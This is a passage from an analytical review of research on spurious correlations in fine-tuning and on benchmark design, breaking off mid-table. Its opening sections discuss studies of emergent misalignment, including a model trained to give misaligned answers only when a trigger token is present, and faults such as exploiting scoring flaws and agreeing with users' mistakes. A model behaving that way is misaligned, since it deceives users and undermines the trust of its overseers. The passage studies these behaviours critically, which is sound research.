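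The comparison fits the data on odd tastes even less well. No answer in that dataset is hostile, yet models fine-tuned on it became misaligned, while models fine-tuned on popular tastes did not. The link between strange preferences and hostility probably came from earlier training, not from the dataset's curator. This looks more like a joint dependency, in which fine-tuning strengthens one trait and the pretrained model connects it to another.

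Even so, one prediction from the comparison holds up. If a trait spreads because nothing in the data contradicts it, adding counterexamples should limit where it appears. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure examples with an unusual token in the prompt and 6,000 secure examples without it. The model gave misaligned answers only when the token was present.

"Shortcut learning" is therefore mostly a new name for emergent misalignment, but it is useful because it draws attention to how the data is framed and to the missing counterexamples. It doesn't explain why a model trained without counterexamples adopts the trait everywhere instead of only in the contexts where the trait appeared in training. Tan and colleagues mention that adopting the trait everywhere may be a more stable solution, and leave a fuller explanation to later work.

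### The restaurant-review test

The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested inoculation on a correlation much like those in classifiers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance were all rated 3 or 4 and the rest 0, 1 or 2. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

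The test included all three models from the earlier comparison, and Wichers and colleagues averaged the results over at least ten runs. The skewed data lowered accuracy, and the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the loss. One prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Similar prompts about food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding a sentence.

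They also looked for a way to choose a prompt before training. They gave each candidate to the original model and measured how much it increased reliance on ambiance. The more a prompt did so, the better it later worked as an inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. A simple formula accounts for this:

change in trait = k · (T_data − T_prompt)

T_data is the level of the trait in the training answers, T_prompt is the level the prompt alone brings out before training, and k is the share of the learning that carries over when the prompt is removed. If the training answers have a level of 80 on a scale of 100 and the untrained model is at 10, ordinary fine-tuning would raise the trait by 70 points. With a prompt that already brings the trait to 70, and k at 0.9, fine-tuning would raise it by only 9 points.

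The formula also predicts when inoculation will interfere with learning the task. In a small experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, and with a prompt asking for brevity, the model learned only playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. Inoculation may therefore be least useful when the unwanted trait is closely related to the task.

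The restaurant test favours the method in some ways, since the correlation is perfect, the list of subjects makes it obvious, and the prompt describes it accurately. Wichers and colleagues also got good results without the lists in a version about food, but somebody still has to know about the correlation beforehand. A vague description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues weakened the effect of their trigger token with a prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token". The shortcut may also remain available after inoculation. When a test prompt included the statement that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did.

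Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, reused the restaurant reviews to study a different intervention. Consistency training makes a model's answers more consistent with each other, for example by sampling several answers, choosing the one the model is most confident in and fine-tuning on that. They deliberately gave models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven consistency training methods. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and the exploitation of scoring flaws, made models more likely to agree with users' mistakes, and had almost no overall effect on the spurious correlation. The last result is unsurprising because a model that overrates reviews mentioning ambiance will mostly do so again when it labels new ones. They excluded runs in which the first fine-tuning had failed to produce the fault, so the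 results don't show how readily ordinary fine-tuning creates it.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A generator can also learn a spurious feature from the grammar of its prompts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Its opening example is a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern.

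The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern for each fact and with one borrowed from another subject area. They also varied the wording with synonyms, antonyms, random words of the right part of speech, and paraphrases with different grammar. Each table cell gives accuracy with the usual pattern and then with the borrowed one.

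| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy roughly halves when a familiar fact appears in the wrong pattern, and the largest model is no more robust than the smallest. Reversing the meaning with antonyms makes almost no difference as long as the pattern stays the same. But random words reduce accuracy to 0.24 or less even in the usual pattern, so the fine-tuned models mostly don't behave like the one in the opening example.

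It's doubtful whether the pattern was spurious in this dataset. Shaib and colleagues made all the sentences neutral to avoid giving away the subject area. The one for countries says that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something, and the one for genres is equally vague. A novel has an author, a genre and a country of origin, and the words don't indicate which one the model should supply. The pattern may have been the best clue available, in which case using it was the right way to do the task. The test would be fairer if the sentences named the relation, especially if a second copy of the model were fine-tuned on the same facts with the patterns shuffled.

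Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. When they replaced words with synonyms in prompts for judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on templates they counted as belonging to the task's domain and 0.48 on the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But they had sorted the templates into these groups by whether the model answered the original wording correctly. A model will usually do better on a reworded question if it got the original right, whatever it has learned about grammar, so a large gap was likely from the start. Another problem, which they acknowledge, is that they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

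### Imitation compared with preferences

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers also use preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which only requires each answer to be labelled good or bad. Preference data can also contain spurious correlations, for example if the chosen answers happen to include dates and the rejected ones don't.

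In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted nine correlations, each in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90% for six of the correlations. For two of the other three, accuracy was close to zero in most runs.

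| Planted correlation | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers contain certain words | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Reading: right answers contain certain words | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
| Reading: right answers contain a date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
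| Reading: the answer is never early in the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| Reading: the right answer is "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in maths and that SFT is stronger at answering questions about a passage. But the methods already differ when the planted correlation is 10%, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of spurious correlations. SFT also ran for three passes through the data and the preference methods for one, and SFT's learning rate was four times KTO's and nearly seven times DPO's. DPO's accuracy on the reading tasks stays between 0.28 and 0.31 whatever the planted correlation, which suggests that DPO may hardly have changed the model. The results table omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, which would have shown whether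 it did.

On the reading tasks, accuracy after SFT fell sharply when the correlation affected what the model should answer, as with "no answer", but not when it concerned an incidental word or date. Maths doesn't fit this pattern, because accuracy rose when most of the right answers in training lay between 1 and 5. The models may have learned the date correlation even though their accuracy on that task held steady, since a model could put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Counting how often dates appear in answers to questions that don't call for one would show whether they did.

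## How the standard benchmarks are built and whether they are too narrow

Researchers usually test remedies for spurious correlations on a few public datasets. Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments are among the best known. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a pretrained network on one of these datasets and report its worst-group accuracy. Critics object that the datasets are contrived, and too narrow for us to learn much from them about ordinary fine-tuning.

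### Four datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds appear more often on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The CelebA benchmark uses unaltered portraits, grouped by hair colour (the label) and gender (the spurious feature). The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

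They also used MultiNLI (the MNLI of earlier sections), in their own split with 206,175 training pairs. They divided the pairs into six groups, according to which of the three labels a pair had and whether any of the words "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" was present. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, which contain a negation word but are labeled entailment. In all three datasets the smallest group is about 1% of the training data, but that is only a few dozen pictures in Waterbirds and well over a thousand examples in each of the other two.

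CivilComments consists of internet comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. The spurious feature is which of nine group identities the comment is about. If many of the comments about a religion are attacks on it, a model can learn to treat any comment about that religion as toxic.

### Three meanings of "contrived"

A benchmark can be contrived because someone planted the spurious feature, because someone set the strength of the correlation by choosing which examples to keep, or because nobody needs the task. The restaurant-review test from the previous section is contrived in the second sense, but its reviews are real and rating them is useful. The four standard datasets also differ on these points.

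| Dataset | Is the feature planted? | Did the makers set the correlation? | Does anyone need the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes, the backgrounds are pasted in | Yes, with a setting in the script that generates the images | Hardly |
| CelebA | No | No, it was already in the portraits | Hardly |
| MultiNLI | No, crowdworkers wrote the words | No, it is a side effect of how they wrote the pairs | Mostly as a test of language understanding |
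| CivilComments | No | No | Yes, for moderating comments |

Only Waterbirds is contrived in all three senses, and CivilComments is contrived in none of them. For all four benchmarks, researchers chose the spurious feature in advance and then scored models on that feature alone.

CelebA's gender labels are binary and record what an annotator saw. Bell and colleagues also argue that linking these labels to hair colour reinforces harmful views of gender, and they conclude that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark.

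### Ordinary training and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group the model does worst on:

θ_DRO = argmin over θ of the largest L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i), summed over the n_g training examples in group g

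The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, first for models trained until they fitted the training set and then for models stopped early.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy stayed above 91% on the image sets and above 81% on MultiNLI in every case.

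Group DRO did little for CelebA and MultiNLI without early stopping because large networks can memorise their training data. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all the groups, so group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. Stopping early prevents this. Under ERM, however, stopping early made the image results much worse. We would expect this from the duck-and-hen model, because it learns the counterexamples last.

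Sagawa and colleagues also found that models generalise worse on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. They therefore gave small groups more weight in training by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned.

Three claims support the view that such benchmarks are too narrow. The first is that each benchmark covers only one or a few known features. The second is that the methods that do well on these benchmarks need information that ordinary datasets lack. The third is that a method's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

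### One known feature at a time

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object that Waterbirds and CelebA link one spurious feature to one label, while real correlations often link groups of features to groups of labels. They also say that these datasets have become too easy, citing a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

The proposed alternative, Spawrious, has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. A text-to-image model generated the pictures, and a captioning model helped to remove those without a recognisable dog. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in jungle during training, and labradors and corgis only in snow or on a beach. A model can't use the background to distinguish a bulldog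 from a dachshund, but it can use it to rule out the other two breeds. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds, so a model that relies on them rules out the correct breed.

With ResNet-18, a smaller image network, average accuracy over the six versions was 63.1% for ERM, 63.5% for group DRO and 71.9% for the best of six methods. On the hardest many-to-many version, ERM reached only 47.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

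Lynch and colleagues also removed the counterexamples from the many-to-many training sets, so these scores don't show that many-to-many correlations are harder in themselves. In those sets, each pair of breeds appears only on its own pair of backgrounds. In the one-to-one sets, 3% or 13% of each breed's pictures have a background that all the breeds share, but no bulldog appears on the labrador's usual background. Waterbirds, by contrast, has 56 waterbirds on land. Lynch and colleagues also chose the difficulty levels by how well ERM did on them, so ERM's low scores on the hard versions are partly a result of the design.

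Spawrious is more contrived than Waterbirds, and its only spurious feature is also the background. UrbanCars and SpuCo, two other datasets from 2023, give models more than one shortcut to use. With UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. If a car's background and an object next to it both predict the label, and a remedy stops the model from using the background, using the object still lowers the loss, so the model may rely on it more than before. On a benchmark that labels only the background, this would look like a success.

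The first claim is therefore true of the four standard sets, and the UrbanCars result shows that it matters. But the remedy is to include more features, and the easiest way is probably to add them artificially, because datasets with two natural shortcuts seldom have labels for both.

### Labels that ordinary datasets lack

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Waterbirds has these labels because each image was made by pasting a bird onto a known background. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails has no such labels, and usually doesn't know which feature it would have to label.

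Group labels also help methods that ignore them in training, because researchers can use the labels to choose settings. Bell and colleagues made group labels available throughout their comparison of 22 methods. They tried 16 random configurations of each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. A method that ignores groups in training could do worse for a user who has to choose its settings by average accuracy.

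Some methods partly answer this objection by inferring the groups or by needing labels for only a small share of the examples, and retraining the last layer needs only a small balanced set. This reduces the labelling required, but somebody usually still has to identify the spurious feature. A benchmark can answer the objection better by withholding the group labels from a method and using them only for scoring. The labels are then an advantage of the benchmark, and the objection applies only to methods that are given them.

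A method can't give more weight to counterexamples if the training data has none. If Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, group DRO would have only two groups, and the background would predict the label perfectly in both. But perfect correlations are probably uncommon in natural data. The MNLI training pairs include 727 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut that nobody added on purpose. The lack of group labels is therefore a more serious gap between benchmarks and ordinary fine-tuning than the lack of counterexamples.

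### Whether rankings carry over

Bell and colleagues started from published scores for the 22 methods on SubpopBench, a collection of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, which contains photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light.

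They then proposed three conditions that a benchmark for spurious correlations should satisfy.

- **ERM failure.** An ordinarily trained model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across the methods.
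- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that measure the same thing.

To decide which benchmarks measure the same thing, they use the statistic K from the first section, which compares an ERM model with a copy that gives small groups extra weight. The copy weights each training example by N/n_g, where N is the size of the training set and n_g is the size of the example's group. A waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86. If K is an average per example, as the size of the published values suggests, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means that in the worst group, the reweighted model typically assigns the right label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model does.

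Bell and colleagues tested K on altered datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. On Waterbirds, K also rose when they covered the birds in noise, and it fell when they covered the backgrounds, which makes the shortcut less useful.

To measure convergent validity, they calculated how closely each benchmark's scores for the methods correlated with those on every other benchmark. They then fitted a line to see how quickly this correlation falls as the difference in K grows. A value of 0.41 means the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference, and a value near zero means that similarity in K makes little or no difference to the correlation.

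| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | 90.50% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | 75.08% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | 72.53% |
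| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | 71.09% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | 80.00% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | 78.22% |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | 91.75% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | 75.58% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – | 37.78% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying backgrounds, fails all three conditions, and that MultiNLI and their own set of animals and plants fail on convergent validity. Waterbirds, the most contrived of the four standard sets, ranks highest for validity. Its pasted birds rank above the real X-rays and comments in other sets, which is a problem for critics of contrived benchmarks.

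The result is weaker than it looks. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by cloning Waterbirds and changing the backgrounds to streets and fields. The two benchmarks have the same K by design, and methods are likely to score similarly on both. Including each in the other's calculation may therefore raise the convergent validity of both.

The finding that MultiNLI fails is also doubtful. K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues say that a K calculated with BERT can't be compared with one calculated with ResNet. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the table, so each can be compared with only one other text benchmark, which isn't enough to fit a line. Their convergent validity must therefore have been calculated by comparing them with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues also say they are criticising the use of MultiNLI for a purpose it wasn't made for, not the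 dataset itself.

The contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++ may be partly due to chance. In their own evaluation, Bell and colleagues report NICO++ scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These rise in steps of 1/45, as they would with three runs on a worst group of 15 test images. If that is right, the best method got 17 of 45 predictions right and group DRO got 15. The standard error on such a score is about 7 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation of the published NICO++ scores across all methods. The top of the Waterbirds ranking isn't stable either, since a method called LISA came first in Bell and colleagues' own evaluation.

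Even so, the third claim doesn't depend on NICO++ alone. Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly, and Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks. A method's win on one of these benchmarks isn't enough reason to choose it for a new dataset.

### Choosing a method for Dollar Street

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on it. They compared this with two simpler policies that choose the method with the best average performance. Across all the benchmarks, that method is group DRO. Across only the valid ones, it is ReSample, which samples the training data so that the groups are equally common.

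The three policies were tested on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world. The model had to recognise 42 kinds of object, and the groups were geographic regions. Worst-group accuracy was 58.65% with group DRO, 58.81% with ReSample and 59.25% with the method that did best on the closest benchmark. The policies ranked as hoped, but their scores span only 0.6 points. The closest benchmark was NICO++, where the choice of best method may depend on one or two images.

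They also treated each of seven benchmarks in turn as the new dataset. Across these and Dollar Street, the closest-benchmark policy beat group DRO by an average of 0.35 points but trailed ReSample by 0.49. Most of that loss came from MetaShift, where the policy scored 72.31% and ReSample scored 80.00%. Leaving out invalid benchmarks therefore helps a little, but the evidence doesn't show that matching on K adds anything.

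Image models do worse on household objects from outside the West. Dollar Street's low K suggests that most of this gap has causes other than a spurious correlation between objects and their surroundings. If so, a better method for removing shortcuts wouldn't close it.

### Where K can mislead

K depends on predicted probabilities, so confident mistakes can outweigh a gain in accuracy. Suppose an ERM model gives the right label a probability of 0.45 on each of ten worst-group examples. With two classes, it gets all ten wrong. The reweighted model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on eight of them and 0.01 on the other two, so it gets 80% right. The average log-probability is −0.80 for the ERM model and −1.01 for the reweighted one, so K is about −0.2. Something like this might explain MultiNLI, where K is negative although group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points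 in Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped runs.

A low K can also mean that reweighting failed to discourage the shortcut. CelebA has the highest K in the table, but when Sagawa and colleagues let networks memorise it, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy. If Bell and colleagues had trained their models that way, CelebA might have appeared to have no spurious correlation worth correcting. They stopped training when the validation loss levelled off, which makes such a failure less likely. They also found that K hardly changed when they used group DRO instead of reweighting (a correlation of 0.97) or varied the learning rate and batch size.

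A more basic limitation is that K needs group labels, and random errors in those labels make it less able to detect the correlation. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, for example, so the methods use its classes as groups instead. The small spread of 0.65 therefore probably means that ERM does about equally well on every class, and a model could still rely heavily on the background. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions depend on well-defined groups. Nobody can therefore apply K to an ordinary fine-tuning dataset whose shortcuts are still unknown.

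### What planting a feature makes possible

The best argument for contrived data is that the experimenter knows what the shortcut is, can change its strength, and can compare the model with a copy trained without the shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses all three advantages in experiments on six open-weight language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters.

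In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The shortcut is a sentence at the end in which the user says the solution is correct, incorrect, or that they are unsure. In the other task, a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The user's opinion is a planted feature, but gender was already in the biographies. Matton and colleagues set the correlation between gender and job by choosing which biographies to include. Where there were too few of one kind, they had a language model change the names and pronouns.

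They call the strength of the correlation p. At p = 0.95, 95% of the attorneys in training are men and 95% of the paralegals are women, while at p = 0.50 gender and job are uncorrelated. They tested every model on data with the same correlation as in training and on data with the correlation reversed. The table gives the average AUC for models fine-tuned to predict only the answer. The balanced copy is the clean copy from the three-way comparison.

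| Model | Opinion, holds | Opinion, reversed | Gender, holds | Gender, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.113 | 0.814 | 0.762 |
| Fine-tuned, p = 0.95 | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.992 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned, balanced | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.956 | 0.945 |

The two shortcuts have different origins. For gender, the gap between the two tests is 0.05 before fine-tuning, 0.61 after fine-tuning on the skewed data and 0.01 after fine-tuning on balanced data, so the skewed data created nearly all of it. For the user's opinion, the gap is already 0.84 before fine-tuning. The models had learned to agree with the user earlier, and balanced fine-tuning removed this tendency while skewed fine-tuning kept it. Someone who saw only the results after skewed fine-tuning would probably have blamed the fine-tuning data for both shortcuts. Few experiments on the standard benchmarks include all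 three conditions.

Matton and colleagues also varied p. When they reversed the correlation at test time, AUC in the gender task fell from 0.950 at p = 0.50 to 0.837 at 0.75 and 0.378 at 0.95. This exaggerates the effect of the training data, because the test also gets harder as p rises. On a test set in which gender and job are unrelated, AUC fell only from 0.950 to 0.793 between the lowest and highest p. They trained each model only once per setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

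Because the experimenters set the correlation, they can also say how large the effect should be. Under their assumptions, changing a man to a woman shifts the log-odds of "paralegal", in a model that has learned the training data perfectly, by

2 · log(p / (1 − p))

which is 2.2 at p = 0.75 and 5.9 at p = 0.95. The original biographies can be placed on the same scale. Their training split has 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, and 173 male and 973 female paralegals. The odds that a person is a man are therefore about nine times as high for attorneys as for paralegals, which again gives a shift of 2.2. So p = 0.75 is almost exactly as strong as the natural correlation, and the main experiments, at p = 0.95, used an odds ratio of 361. At the natural strength the shortcut still does damage (0.837 against 0.950), but it doesn't make the model worse than chance, as it does at 0.95. A study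 of the original biographies alone would have given one point on this curve and no way to tell how the effect grows.

As is usual for such remedies, the one that Matton and colleagues propose requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. Its simplest form rewrites each test input once for every value of the shortcut and averages the model's answers. This raised AUC on the reversed gender test from 0.378 to 0.945, as high as for the balanced copy.

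### Contrivance or generalising from it

Contrivance and narrowness are separate complaints. CivilComments is natural in all three senses but covers only one kind of feature, while UrbanCars is more contrived but covers more kinds. Replacing planted features with natural ones would therefore not make a benchmark broader.

Whether contrivance matters depends on the claim a benchmark is meant to support. Planted features provide good evidence that skewed fine-tuning data can create a shortcut, because the experimenter can remove the correlation and watch the shortcut disappear. But it is hard to infer from them how common or severe such shortcuts are in practice, because planted features tend to be easy to learn and benchmark designers tend to make the correlation strong enough for ERM to fail.

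Claims about remedies fall somewhere in between, and there is a little evidence that some remedies transfer. Citybirds was the benchmark closest in K to the CheXpert X-rays. The best method on Citybirds gives more weight to small groups. On the X-rays, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.95%, close to the 75.08% of the best method there. Race and gender in X-rays have little in common with streets behind birds, but in both cases the experimenters knew the groups and had labels for them. The main concern, more than the contrived nature of the benchmarks, is therefore whether remedies tested on labelled groups also work on data in which nobody has identified the shortcut.

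### Whether models have already seen the tests

Public test sets get copied around the web, so a language model's pretraining data may include them. If the model has memorised the answers, its score is weak evidence of whether it relies on shortcuts or understands the task.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, investigated this for MultiNLI. Models get many of its pairs right even after somebody deletes all the nouns, and either memory or leftover cues such as "never" could explain that. They measured the share of a model's above-chance performance that survives the deletion:

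R = 100 · (s_deleted − c) / (s_intact − c)

where s is the score and c is chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns, which gives an R of 72. They also tested eight large language models without fine-tuning them. All the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a later dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before it answers, kept 43% and 38%.

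Memorization doesn't explain the difference well. The OLMo models' pretraining data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for exact 13-word sequences from the tests. They found text from 21% of the MultiNLI premises and from 72% of those in the first round of ANLI, where models were less robust. They also made 80 comparisons between pairs whose premise they had found and pairs whose premise they hadn't. Only seven showed a reliable difference, and not all in the same direction.

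They then wrote new tests from Wikipedia text that had appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't among those tested wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. In 168 of the pairs the hypotheses imitate MultiNLI's style, and in 148 they avoid its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations (50% to 75%) than on the pairs that avoid the cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more on the pairs that avoid the cues. No model could have memorised these pairs, so the cues are a better explanation than memorisation.

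There are few new pairs, and most had only one volunteer check them. A simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 65.5% of the imitations right, compared with 54.3% of MultiNLI, so the imitations also contain more cues than the original. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that the models available only through a company's servers have memorised MultiNLI. The study doesn't cover CivilComments or any image benchmark.

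All eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs without cues, so the result doesn't mean that they need cues to solve such pairs. MultiNLI can't distinguish a model that draws the inference from one that reacts to "never", and new pairs written in the same way would have the same defect. The language models also responded to these cues without any fine-tuning on the task, so if one is later fine-tuned on MultiNLI, part of its reliance on negation may predate the fine-tuning.

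## SpuriVerse: a benchmark drawn from the errors of pretrained models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark of questions about photographs that vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, get wrong because of a misleading feature. The benchmark doesn't study fine-tuning data, although the abstract of an earlier version of the paper opened by complaining that benchmarks for studying the effects of fine-tuning "involve contrived settings and narrow tasks". Yang and colleagues dropped the complaint from the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS. In both versions, they call deliberately skewed training sets particularly useful for finding out whether a model learns a spurious correlation from them.

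The SpuriVerse paper describes the models it tests as pretrained, but their developers had already fine-tuned all of them to follow instructions. The errors could therefore come from either pretraining or that fine-tuning. In both cases, someone who fine-tunes one of these models further inherits the errors.

### From 55,911 questions to 124

Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, from the public benchmarks SEED-Bench, SEED-Bench-2, NaturalBench and A-OKVQA. GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. They then had GPT-4o pick out the errors that came from a spurious correlation and name the features responsible, which left 1,717. Two members of the team reviewed these, corrected the features where necessary, and kept 194.

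For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene in which the correct answer stays the same, one with the suspect feature and one without it. The image generator Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each description. The pictures with the feature are called the spurious group and those without it the core group. A question stayed in the benchmark if

max over f of [Acc(f, core) − Acc(f, spurious)] ≥ 0.30

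where f is GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max, and Acc is the share of the ten pictures on which that model answers correctly. In all, 124 questions passed. Each contributes its original photograph, called the anchor, and its ten spurious pictures, for a total of 1,364 items.

One of the paper's examples is a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine, where a model might say the weather is rainy. If Gemini answers "sunny" for nine of the ten generated pictures without an umbrella and for five of the ten with one, the gap is 40 percentage points, and the question stays in the benchmark regardless of the other two models' results.

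The published prompt for GPT-4o's review contains the statement that the error "is most likely due to spurious correlation" and a request for the top two features. It includes no option to disagree, so it's unclear how this step rejected 85% of the errors.

### What the benchmark counts as spurious

Yang and colleagues want cases where a model relies too much on a dominant correlation that may be relevant but isn't generally reliable. This is looser than the definition in the first section. A good model should use the umbrella, for example, but give it less weight than a blue sky.

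The researchers had GPT-4.5 sort the 124 correlations into six categories and checked the result. Object co-occurrence (33.1%) fits the usual definition of a spurious correlation well, as when a model mistakes walking with ski poles for skiing. The largest category, visual predominance (37.1%), looks more like a failure of attention, as when a model overlooks someone sitting in a corner because another figure is jumping in the middle of the picture. In another category, visual resemblance, a model mistakes a mannequin for a real person, which can be explained without any correlation in the training data. More than a third of SpuriVerse may therefore measure something other than spurious correlations.

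### Scores of 15 models

The table gives accuracy in percent. The 1,240 ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks, in the same proportions as the anchors. Guessing would score 40.7% on SpuriVerse, which is above 25% because many questions have fewer than four options.

| Model | Anchors, June 2025 | Anchors, final version | Spurious pictures, final | Ordinary questions, final |
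|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
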